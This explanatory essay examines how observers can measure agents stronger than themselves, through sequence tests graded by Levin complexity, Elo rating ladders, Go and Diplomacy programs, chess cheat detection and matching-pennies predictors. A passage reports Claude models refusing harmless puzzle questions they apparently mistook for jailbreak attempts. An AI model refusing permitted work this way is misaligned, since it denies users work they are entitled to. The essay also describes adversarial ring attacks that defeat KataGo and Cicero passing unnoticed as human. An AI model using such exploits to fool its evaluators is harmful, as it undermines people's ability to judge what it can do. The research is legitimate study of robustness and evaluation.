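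Now suppose that ten people of ability 0 all fail a question. If its difficulty is 5, each of them had a 0.7% chance of solving it, and all ten would fail 94% of the time. If its difficulty is 50, all ten would practically always fail, so their failures barely help to distinguish the two difficulties. Testing thousands of people could rule out a difficulty of 5 but would not distinguish 50 from 100. As long as everyone fails, the best-fitting difficulty is infinity, however hard the question really is.

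An examiner who wants to grade unsolved questions therefore has to work out their difficulty from the questions themselves.

### Levin's measure of difficulty

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), a preprint, describes C-test ONE, a test whose questions may be too hard for the examiner to solve. Hernández-Orallo published the original C-test with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998. The examiner invents a rule, works out the sequence it produces, and shows the agent only the first part, which the agent has to continue. The examiner knows the right continuation, just as someone who multiplies two secret primes knows the factors of the product. Producing a sequence from a rule is routine, but the examiner may be unable to find the rule from the sequence alone.

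To grade the sequences, Hernández-Orallo uses a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)\,\}$$

Here p is any program that produces x, ℓ is the program's length in bits and τ is the number of steps it runs for. The difficulty of x is the smallest total for any such program.

The formula comes from imagining someone who doesn't know the rule and searches for it by trying every program, starting with short ones and gradually giving each more time. There are 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so the search takes roughly 2^ℓ × τ steps to reach the right one. Taking the logarithm gives ℓ + log₂ τ, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the number of steps. For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a difficulty of 30 bits, which means a search of about a billion steps.

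Levin's measure avoids one fault of optimisation power, which gave 9,999,999 bits to the easy task of writing ten million identical digits. The task is easy by Levin's measure because the program is very short and running it for ten million steps adds only about 23 bits. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure can also be computed. It counts running time, so people can abandon a program once it has run too long to give the smallest total.

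### Building and grading one question

Programs in C-test ONE are English phrases, and a language model runs them. Hernández-Orallo mainly used Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He measures a phrase's length by how improbable it is under the model, given the visible part of the sequence. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long. The running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes while working out the answer.

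One of the questions begins

yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5

and asks for the next five terms. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, had written the rule: take the months in order, spell each backwards, keep the first three letters and add the term's number. January gives yra1, and June gives enu6. Gemini then ran the rule again in a separate session, to confirm that it always produced the same sequence.

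The examiner next checks that the visible terms point to one continuation. No finite sequence rules out every alternative, because someone can always propose the same rule with an exception at the next term. Hernández-Orallo instead requires that no rival rule of similar complexity continues the sequence differently. For example, the letters a, b, b, c, c fail. They could be the start of one a, two b's and three c's, which makes the next letter c, or a single a followed by each later letter twice, which makes it d. Both rules are about equally simple, so the examiner has to show more letters.

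For the question about the months, the simplest statement of the rule had a complexity of 128.3 bits. Hernández-Orallo added a margin of 20.6 bits, the complexity of the shortest phrase that adds an exception, so any rival rule of 148.9 bits or less would have disqualified the question. The simplest rival listed the five terms and then continued with a constant. Its complexity was 159.5 bits, so five terms were enough.

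To estimate the difficulty, the examiner gave Qwen the five terms with various hints. Without a hint, Qwen treated the letters as numbers and made no progress. With the hint "nth month", it found four of the next 20 terms. With the 39.5-bit hint "Month names reversed", it found all 20 after writing 1,792 tokens. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,792, which is 10.8, to the length of the hint gives a difficulty of 50.3 bits. This is probably slightly too high, because the examiner never tried "Months reversed", which is only 38.0 bits.

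Twelve AI models then had three attempts each, without hints. The six strongest answered correctly every time. The most common wrong answer repeated the same five groups of letters with new numbers, starting with yra6.

The figure of 50.3 bits depends on the reference model, Qwen3-14B, as well as on the question. A smaller Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning both needed the whole rule before they could continue the sequence, so the difficulty measured with them was 113.5 and 127.7 bits respectively. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about universal intelligence, where the score depends on the choice of reference computer. In practice, the choice of reference model hardly affected the ranking of the twelve examinees, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 across the three models.

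### How twelve models did

Gemini generated 151 questions. Of these, 107 gave the same sequence when it ran the rule again, 71 of those had no cheap rival, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of those with some hint or none. These 51 are the certified questions. Success fell steadily as their difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
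| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Over the 51 questions, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder question always had a lower success rate. A much cruder measure, the number of characters in Gemini's original rule, did nearly as well, at −0.68. Leaving running time out of Levin's formula changed the correlation by only 0.01, and with so few questions Hernández-Orallo could not show that the formula was better than most of the other complexity measures he tried. The results are good evidence that rules which take longer to state are harder to find, but weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular.

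Hernández-Orallo also fitted a curve to each model's results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the curve falls below a one-third success rate at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380 bits. He argues that questions in this range could measure agents well beyond today's best, but concedes that there are only ten of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on them runs from 3% to 56%, so its true rate may be above one third.

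One of the ten, at 201 bits, starts like the periodic table, with hydrogen, helium, lithium and beryllium, but then skips boron. The rule keeps two numbers, which start at 1 and 3. At each step it prints the chemical symbol of the element with the smaller number, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result is larger than 118. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the doubling and the subtraction but missed the second number, and failed all three attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had invented the rule, also failed all three. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were right more often than not.

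So an examiner can set a question that it cannot answer, but it is less clear that a much weaker examiner could set good questions for a much stronger agent. Qwen3-14B is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gemini wrote the questions and was itself one of the six strongest examinees. Gemini solved 54% of the 71 questions without simple rivals, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference model must also be fairly able, because it has to follow a rule correctly before the question counts. The smaller Qwen model certified only 32 questions, and none of the ten hardest.

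A weak examiner may also overlook a good answer. Hernández-Orallo found afterwards that three of the 51 questions had a simpler reading that Gemini had missed. One used only the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each is the sum of the two before). The five terms shown all came from single-digit numbers, so nothing in them suggested dropping the first digit of 13. The examinees tended to give the same "wrong" continuation to such questions, and this agreement can help an examiner find faults in its own answer key. Without the faulty questions, the correlation strengthens to −0.84.

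The difficulty estimates can be too high or too low. Two of the ten questions rated hardest were fairly easy for the strongest models, which solved them on 61% and 78% of attempts. Qwen had needed descriptions that spelled out lists such as the days of the week and the colours of the rainbow, which raised their difficulty estimates. An estimate could be too low for a rule that scrambles numbers with a good cipher. Such a rule may take one line to state and an instant to run, while the output gives no clue to it. Levin's measure would rate the question as easy, though perhaps nobody could solve it. The test included no such rule, because a language model working without a calculator cannot run one.

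Anthropic's models failed some questions because they refused to answer, not because the questions were too difficult. They may have refused because the odd strings of letters resembled attempts to get round their safety rules. Refusals were most common on the hardest questions. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass a refused question to another model. For Claude Fable 5.1, the other model supplied about two fifths of the answers, so the score measures the two models combined.

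### What other tests count as correct

Two other recent tests mention superintelligence in their titles, but they decide what is correct in different ways.

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, also uses sequences, most of them strings of ones and zeros. It rests on the idea that understanding a sequence means compressing it, so a good answer is a short program that reproduces the sequence. The examiner can run the program and measure its length without knowing any rule behind the sequence, and an agent could find a shorter program than the examiner has. According to Hernández-Orallo, the main finding is that language models mostly give a program that just prints the sequence, which is accurate but compresses nothing. Hernández-Orallo, who created a competing test, objects that SuperARC has a fixed list of questions and does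 not rule out rival continuations, so an examiner could mark a reasonable prediction wrong. He also dislikes its use of binary strings, which is meant to remove the influence of human culture. His own test deliberately uses cultural knowledge, and he lists the resulting bias towards English and Western culture among its limitations.

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts. It has 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each with a reference result and a program that scores the agent's work. The team spent more than 31,000 hours preparing and checking the projects. An agent attempts each project several times, with less help each time. Across 18 combinations of model and supporting software, the average score was 50.9 out of 100 with full instructions, 29.1 when the agent knew only which method to use, and 26.6 when it had only the goal and the data.

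The versions with less help separate agents that score almost equally with full instructions. With instructions, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in its strongest setting, scored 71.8. With only the goal and the data, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 51.6 to 40.7, though Claude Opus 5 had only a single run. Giving agents less help still does not remove the ceiling on the score. An agent with full marks would have matched the experts' results on its own, but the score would not measure how far it surpassed them. If it found a better result than theirs, it might even lose marks.

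Some of the projects partly avoid this problem because the examiners hide a rule they already know. In one, the examiners know the equation that governs a physical system, and the agent sees only data on how the system behaves. The answer key therefore doesn't depend on how well any expert could infer the equation from the data. But Zhou and colleagues have no scale like Levin's for measuring how much harder one such project is than another.

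### From sequence puzzles to general capability

The best evidence that C-test ONE measures more than skill at sequences is that its scores correlate with those on Epoch's Capabilities Index. For the ten of its twelve examinees that have both scores, the correlation is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97.

This is encouraging, but the ten models range from small, cheap ones to some of the best available, which are better at almost everything. Almost any sensible test would probably correlate with the index over such a range. The models also have similar designs and training. People who do well on number and letter series also tend to do well on other mental tests, but neither pattern has to hold for an agent built differently. The program that generates the sequences is public, so a company could train a system on millions of them. Testing the system on new sequences would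 stop it from relying on memorised answers, but it would still benefit from the practice. The result might be a system that, like a chess computer, is very good at one task and can't do others.

The hardest questions require finding arbitrary procedures, and few problems outside puzzles are like that. One of these questions, at 303 bits, lists snooker balls with numbers: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The fourth number comes from multiplying 4 by the value of the brown ball, also 4, and squaring the result to get 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. If the result were even, it would then be halved. None of the twelve models solved this question on any attempt. An agent that did would be extraordinarily good at finding hidden procedures, since it could hardly have guessed five terms in a row.

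Scientific discoveries may be hard for a different reason. The law that planets move in ellipses takes one sentence to state, so a language model trained on modern English would rate it as simple. It was hard to find because astronomers had to give up the idea that the heavens move in circles. A measure based on today's language gives an idea a low score once it has become familiar. An idea that humans have never had could score higher because the examiner would have to spell it out at length, but the examiner would need to have the idea first.

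METR's newer tasks suggest that skill at checkable problems does not automatically carry over to other work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative as long as the human judges are better at the work than the models. If the models became better than the judges, METR would face the problem Manheim describes, and the judges might reject good designs because they did not understand them.

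A claim about general capability would therefore need graded questions of many kinds. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step, with difficulty measured by the complexity of the simplest winning strategy rather than the length of the rules, since a game with short rules, such as Go, can be very hard to play well. Such games would extend the method to planning and acting, though the examiner would still need to know a winning strategy for each game to grade it.

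## Contests and rating scales

A contest can measure ability without an expert judge because the rules decide who has won. Someone who knows only how the chess pieces move can recognise checkmate without understanding the moves that led to it. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. As Regan recounts in *Chess and Informatics* (2017), Levy won the match that settled the bet by 4.5 points to 1.5, and nobody had to agree first on how well the program understood chess.

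### From results to ratings

A single win may be luck, so chess players rely on ratings, which summarise many games. Arpad Elo devised the usual system in the 1950s. An Elo rating is a number estimated from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each expect 50%, and a player with a 100-point advantage expects 64%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more of them if the result was a surprise. If the winner can take at most 20 points, the 100-point favourite gains about 7 for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

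An advantage of 100 points takes many games to detect. Suppose an observer plays 80 games against an agent, with no draws, and will call the agent stronger if the agent wins at least 48. An agent of equal strength would pass this test about one time in 20, and an agent 100 points stronger would pass about four times in five.

Draws can make a match more informative. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports a match in which AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, played the chess program Stockfish and had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. This score of 64% also implies a lead of 100 points. But if the two programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would win all 28 decisive games in only about one in 270 million such matches.

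When the gap is very large, the observer can easily tell who is stronger but not by how much. The observer expects to score about 1% against an agent rated 800 points higher, and about 0.01% against one rated 1,600 points higher. The observer would lose all of 100 games to the first agent 37% of the time and to the second 99% of the time, so a hundred straight defeats are only 2.7 times as likely against the stronger agent. It would take about 300 straight defeats to make the 800-point agent an unlikely opponent. Manheim notes that even a grandmaster might not be able to tell, by playing a chess program, whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman.

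A partial remedy in Go is to let the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. An observer who would lose every even game against two agents might win half the time with four extra stones against one, but need eight against the other. The number of stones then measures a gap in strength that even games could not.

### Ladders beyond human level

Observers can also use intermediate players to measure a gap that is too wide for direct games. Suppose that four programs rank above the best human, each rated 400 points higher than the player below it. Each program beats the player below it in about ten games out of eleven, so a few dozen games per step give a rough estimate of the gap. The best human would beat the top program about once in 10,000 games, but the program can be rated without playing those games. According to Manheim, people know from ranking programs against each other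 that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best grandmasters.

Google DeepMind (2017) published a ladder of this kind for Go. It starts with an older program, Crazy Stone, at about 1,900. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself from the rules alone. AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above those of the best humans, according to *Truth from Zero*. The rating formula predicts that a human 1,500 points behind would win about one game in 5,600, but no human has played enough games to check this.

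*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates the rating of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The estimate depends heavily on its first step, which compares another program, ELF OpenGo, with human players. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The paper assumes that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, who was rated 3,845, and so rates it at 4,245 or higher. The paper then uses games between programs, and the usual effect of letting a program search for longer, to estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing.

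But winning all twenty games only supports a win rate of at least 83%, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An 83% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 280 points, not 400. Using the smaller lead for the bottom step would lower KataGo's estimated rating by 120 points.

A ladder also assumes that the gaps between ratings can be added together. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Based on the first two figures alone, A would lead B by 35 points and B would lead C by 14, so the formula would predict that A beats C 57% of the time, far below the actual 90%. In other games the prediction could be too high. DeepMind estimated in 2017 that its program Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, but cautioned that it would not have the same advantage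 over top human players.

A rating scale does not normally show how far its top player is from perfect play. Hex on a small board is an exception, because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could therefore set perfect play at zero, so that a rating of −200 means 200 points below perfect. Nobody knows what perfect play is in Go, so the distance between it and AlphaGo Zero is unknown.

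### Master, the anonymous Go player

On December 29, 2016, an unknown player appeared on Tygem, a Korean Go website, and began beating professionals. It soon took the name Master, and later moved to a Chinese site. By January 4 it had 60 wins and no losses, including three wins over Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. (One opponent's internet connection failed after a few moves, and the site recorded a draw.)

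Observers quickly concluded that Master was a machine. Dou (2017), in *Is AlphaGo the Master?*, called this the "essentially universal consensus" before anyone had confirmed it. The suspicion grew with each win, according to the European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*. Quartz reports that Yu Bin, coach of the Chinese national team, argued that only a robot could make a move almost every five seconds. The evidence of Master's strength came from its wins rather than its speed.

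Observers could not work out who had built Master. Kotaku Australia thought Google was unlikely, because it had publicised AlphaGo's earlier matches so heavily, and listed Japanese, South Korean and Chinese projects as possible sources. It also mentioned signs of human involvement, such as a polite message declining a game. On January 4 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. The wins could not have shown who built it, because any program of the same strength would probably have won too.

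The observers also already knew that a program could play at this level, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee nine months earlier. Without that knowledge, they would have had to take other explanations more seriously, such as a fault in the website or a group of professionals sharing an account.

Sixty straight wins imply, with 95% confidence, that Master was at least about 500 points stronger than its average opponent, but they set no upper limit. Most of the games were also very fast, which favours computers. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom nevertheless expected the results to correlate strongly with those of slower games, according to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*. His prediction held for Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a slow match against Master in May 2017.

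Master's opponents could learn from losing to it without understanding its moves. Gu Li, one of the professionals it beat, wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" (Fortune, 2017). He had offered 100,000 yuan to any human who could beat Master, and nobody claimed it.

### Cicero, the unnoticed Diplomacy player

Strong play does not always reveal that a player is a machine. Between August and October 2022, researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and negotiate in private between moves. Alliances are essential, so Cicero had to write messages to persuade people to cooperate with it.

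Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing a machine. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a post-game chat, but the other players did not follow it up.

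One reason is that Cicero was good but not superhuman, so its results were within the range of a strong human player. Each opponent also had little evidence. Forty games with six opponents each make 240 places, or about three games per person, and even an excellent Diplomacy player often loses. Cicero's record was impressive only to someone who could see all 40 games together, whereas the Go community was watching Master's one undefeated account and pooling its observations.

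### Detecting computer help in chess

Chess players who secretly get moves from a computer pose a similar problem, because the observer sees a human at the board and has to infer from the moves that a machine is involved. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a chess master, began working on this problem after accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match. He developed a statistical model with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading.

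The obvious method is to count how often the player's moves match the first choice of a chess engine, a program that plays and analyses chess. This can incriminate honest players. Regan and colleagues describe a grandmaster who lost quickly and accused his opponent of using the engine Rybka because so many of his moves matched the engine's, but on closer analysis the moves were fairly obvious. Bobby Fischer matched Rybka 3 on 67% of his moves during a run of 20 games in 1970, when no computer could have helped him. A player suspected of cheating in India in 2006 matched it on only 62%.

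Regan's model therefore asks how often an unaided player of a given strength would match the engine in those particular positions. For each position, the input is a list of the possible moves and the engine's valuation of each, in pawns. The probability that the player chooses the move that the engine ranks in place i is

$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((d_i/\sigma)^c\right)}$$

where p₁ is the probability of the engine's favourite move and d_i is how much worse the engine thinks the other move is. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes p₁. The other two parameters describe the player. A low σ means that the player can distinguish small differences in value, and a high c means that the player seldom makes a serious blunder. Regan estimates both from games by players of known strength. His main reference set has 9,020 moves from world championship events.

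Suppose a position has three sensible moves, and the second and third are 0.1 and 0.4 pawns worse than the first. A player with σ = 0.1 and c = 0.5 chooses them 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. A weaker player with σ = 0.4 and the same c chooses them 51%, 33% and 16% of the time. If there are only two moves and the second is 2.5 pawns worse, the stronger player chooses the better one about 98% of the time, so a match in that position is hardly suspicious.

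The expected number of matches is the sum of p₁ over all the positions. The model treats the moves as independent, so the variance is the sum of p₁(1 − p₁). If a player has a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of 300 moves, the expected number is 165 and the standard deviation is 8.6. A player who matches 195 times is 3.5 standard deviations above expectation, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 performances. That is strong evidence against a player who was already suspected for another reason. It is much weaker if the organisers have checked thousands of players, because they should expect to find an honest one with such a score.

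The method takes both the best move and the size of each mistake from a reference engine, so that engine must be strong. The match rate also depends on which engine is used. One suspected player matched an earlier version of Rybka on 88% of about 100 moves but matched Hiarcs 10, another engine, on only 71%. Regan uses a panel of engines partly for this reason.

The model detects play that resembles a known engine's more closely than the player's strength would explain. If a cheat had help from something far stronger than every engine on the panel, the model would count some of the helper's best moves as mistakes, as Crafty did with Fischer's. The player might still look too good to be human, but the model could not measure how strong the play was.

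### Results that do not fit one scale

Ratings place every player on a single scale, which cannot represent non-transitive results, where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each always beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in games whose results are certain.

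A rating list does not show whether players beat one another in cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the Elo system settles on a unique set of ratings even when its assumptions are false, so stable ratings are no evidence that a single scale fits the players. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites cycles in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites non-transitive results among Go programs and in human chess.

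Wang and colleagues found an exception to some researchers' argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make rating ladders most reliable at the top. They trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

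The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Rated only on its games at 4,096 visits, it would place about 600 points above KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

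KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. All of them stopped the original adversary from winning regularly, but new adversaries beat each one:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or its replacement's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
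| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Ring, by the last of those attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A new program with a different kind of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

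More search sometimes helped. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when its opponent used 4,096 visits. But human players see little difference between these rings and can easily learn to defend against all of them.

KataGo is still far stronger than any person against opponents who simply try to play good Go. Its rating describes those games and does not cover opponents who have searched for a flaw. The researchers could also run KataGo's network on any position they liked while training the adversary, which most observers would be unable to do.

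An observer can guard against a misleading victory by making the winner play many different opponents, including weak ones. The adversary would have failed this test at once. Looking at how the agent won also helps. An earlier adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too soon. Under the computer rules used, KataGo then got no points for territory in which the adversary had a few hopeless stones, so the adversary won. Amateurs beat this earlier adversary easily.

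### From games to other contests

A victory in one game is weak evidence of ability elsewhere, because the winner may be a specialist like Deep Blue. AlphaZero is somewhat better evidence of breadth, since one learning method produced world-class players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But each game needed its own training, so the breadth belongs more to the method than to any of the trained players. Winning at games invented after the agent was trained would be more convincing, especially if the games had little in common. Diplomacy calls for skills that matter in politics, but it differs from real negotiation. The games played by the AI system Cicero had no lasting consequences for anyone, and real negotiators can often check each other's promises or go to court.

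Outside games, hacking is among the contests with the clearest winners, because an attacker either obtains a secret file or does not. The defender can plant a file with random contents and check whether the attacker can reproduce them. Financial trading results can also be measured, though a lucky trader can look skilled for years. In business, war and elections, people usually know who won, but one side often starts with more money, soldiers or supporters. In chess, both players have the same pieces and can play many games to find out who is better, which is rarely possible in war. A win is better evidence of skill when it goes to the side that started at a disadvantage, as when Pelrine won after giving his opponent nine stones.

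In other contests, people choose the winner. A jury may side with the more persuasive lawyer even when the other side is right. Popular chatbot rankings also depend on people's judgment, since voters see two answers to a question and pick the one they think is better. The resulting ratings are calculated much like chess ratings, but they measure what voters prefer, because a voter who can't tell that an answer is wrong may vote for it.

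## Predicting the observer and recognising its patterns

In some contests, players win only by guessing what their opponents will do. The simplest is matching pennies. The observer secretly lays down a coin showing heads or tails, and the agent lays down another. The agent wins if the coins match, and the observer wins if they differ. Playing well takes no special knowledge, so an agent that keeps winning has probably found a pattern in the observer's choices.

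Suppose the observer tries to be unpredictable but switches from their last choice 60% of the time, because long runs of heads don't feel random. An agent that always bets on a switch will win about 120 rounds out of 200. An agent guessing at random would win 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so 120 wins is about 2.8 standard deviations above chance. Random guessing would do that well in about one match in 350.

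This is good evidence that the agent has found the habit, but weak evidence of how clever it is, since a one-line program can bet on a switch. If the observer's choices have no other pattern, even a superintelligence can't win more than 60% of rounds on average. The highest possible average win rate therefore depends on how predictable the observer is.

If the observer tosses the coin instead of choosing a side, no agent can guess right more than 50% of the time on average, because each guess is equally likely to be right or wrong. But the observer can't do better than 50% either, even against an agent that always plays heads. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, add that an agent has no reason to hide its own patterns from an opponent who will toss a coin whatever the agent does.

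The coin protects the observer only if the agent has no access to it. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, imagine someone who calls a coin toss correctly by measuring the coin's initial motion with sensors and calculating how it will land. A hidden camera could also reveal the result. The observer can rule out both methods by making the agent write down its guess before the toss.

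### Mind reading with 16 bits of memory

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Labs to play matching pennies against their colleagues. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon as saying that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method than to John von Neumann's. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had analysed the game mathematically. The safe strategy is to choose at random. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles at a similar game by judging how cunning each opponent is.

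Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, explain how the two machines worked. Shannon's sorted the rounds into eight situations, using three facts about the human player:

- whether the player won the round before last;
- whether the player then switched or repeated their choice;
- whether the player won the last round.

For each situation, the machine stored whether the player had switched or repeated on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. For example, if a player lost, switched and lost again, and had switched after this sequence the last two times, the machine predicted another switch.

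Storing two bits for each of eight situations takes 16 bits of memory. A South China Morning Post reviewer of a book by William Poundstone wrote that this was enough to beat every challenger, but thought it "a bit of a stretch" to call that outsmarting people.

Hagelbarger's machine was larger. In each situation it kept a count of whether repeating or switching had won, and it remembered its own last two results there. It followed the count if it had won both times, followed it with 75% probability if it had won once, and played at random if it had lost both. The random play limited how much an opponent could gain by working out the machine's habits. Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presented the machine as a step towards computers that could adjust to telephone customers' changing needs.

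*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53.3%, but over so many rounds it is 6.5 standard deviations above chance. The win rate in the 200-round example was much higher, but it was only 2.8 standard deviations above chance. A very long match can therefore give overwhelming evidence of even a slight skill.

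The engineers then built a third machine to act as umpire and let the two play each other for several thousand games. Shannon's machine had about half as many relays (electrical switches) but won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues wrote software versions and ran ten matches of 200 rounds. Shannon's won all ten, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Hagelbarger's had led three of them after 50 rounds, probably because neither machine had yet gathered enough data to predict well. So a simpler machine can win a prediction contest against a more complicated one.

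Breazu and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for earlier stretches of the game resembling the last few rounds and predicts that the opponent will do what they did then. It beat both older designs in every 200-round match.

Later programs have used similar methods. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes an online version of the game that physicists used to collect unpredictable choices from the public for experiments in quantum mechanics. Its prediction program looked for patterns of at most three choices, such as usually choosing 1 after two 0s. In 2020 Lei Wang and colleagues reported a rock-paper-scissors program that combined several simple predictors, each with a different memory length, and relied on whichever had recently done best. It beat more than 95% of the 52 people who each played it for 300 rounds.

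Tian and colleagues took an approach closer to that of Poe's schoolboy, writing a program that estimates how many steps ahead a person is reasoning. In their game, the person wins by matching the machine's choice. At the lowest level, the person assumes that the machine will repeat its last choice, and copies it. One level up, the person assumes that the machine expects them to repeat their own last choice and will avoid it, so they switch. The program allows for mistakes, and after every round it updates its estimates of how likely the person is to change level after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers. If each match were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about once in 237,000 times.

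With only two options, the choices soon repeat as the level of reasoning rises. A person reasoning at level four makes the same choice as a person at level zero, so an observer can't tell from the choices whether an opponent is thinking deeply or hardly at all.

### Habits that strangers share

An agent can predict an observer it has never met if the observer behaves like other people. Poundstone's book excerpt *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes an American radio series from 1937 that tested its listeners for telepathy. People in a Chicago studio concentrated on choices, such as black or white, that a roulette wheel had made, and listeners posted in what they sensed. The most popular guesses were right so often that the programme's sponsor put the odds against coincidence at 10^19 to one.

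Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist working on the programme, found he could predict the listeners' guesses without knowing what the wheel had chosen. When he asked people to invent a sequence of five heads and tails, 78% began with heads. Listeners preferred sequences that looked well mixed, and they sent in the pattern heads, heads, tails, heads, tails almost 30 times as often as five tails. Ten of the wheel's fifteen sequences happened to be popular ones, so a great many listeners guessed them correctly.

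The sponsor's odds were probably wrong because they treated each guess as a separate piece of evidence. If a million people share a habit and the wheel happens to match it, that is closer to one coincidence than to a million. An observer should likewise be careful not to count each correct guess as separate evidence when an agent predicts what a roomful of people will choose.

An opponent can also defeat people repeatedly without predicting them. Bacteria evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another because those that happen to survive each drug multiply, though the result can look like anticipation.

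### How complex a predictor has to be

Shannon's machine could be tiny because it only had to find simple habits. Shane Legg, who devised the universal intelligence measure with Hutter, proved in 2006 that no predictor a computer can run will succeed on every pattern. His argument needs only a short program. It runs the predictor on the sequence so far, sees whether the predictor expects 0 or 1 next, and outputs the other digit. The predictor is then wrong every time. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. (Complexity here is again the length of the shortest program.)

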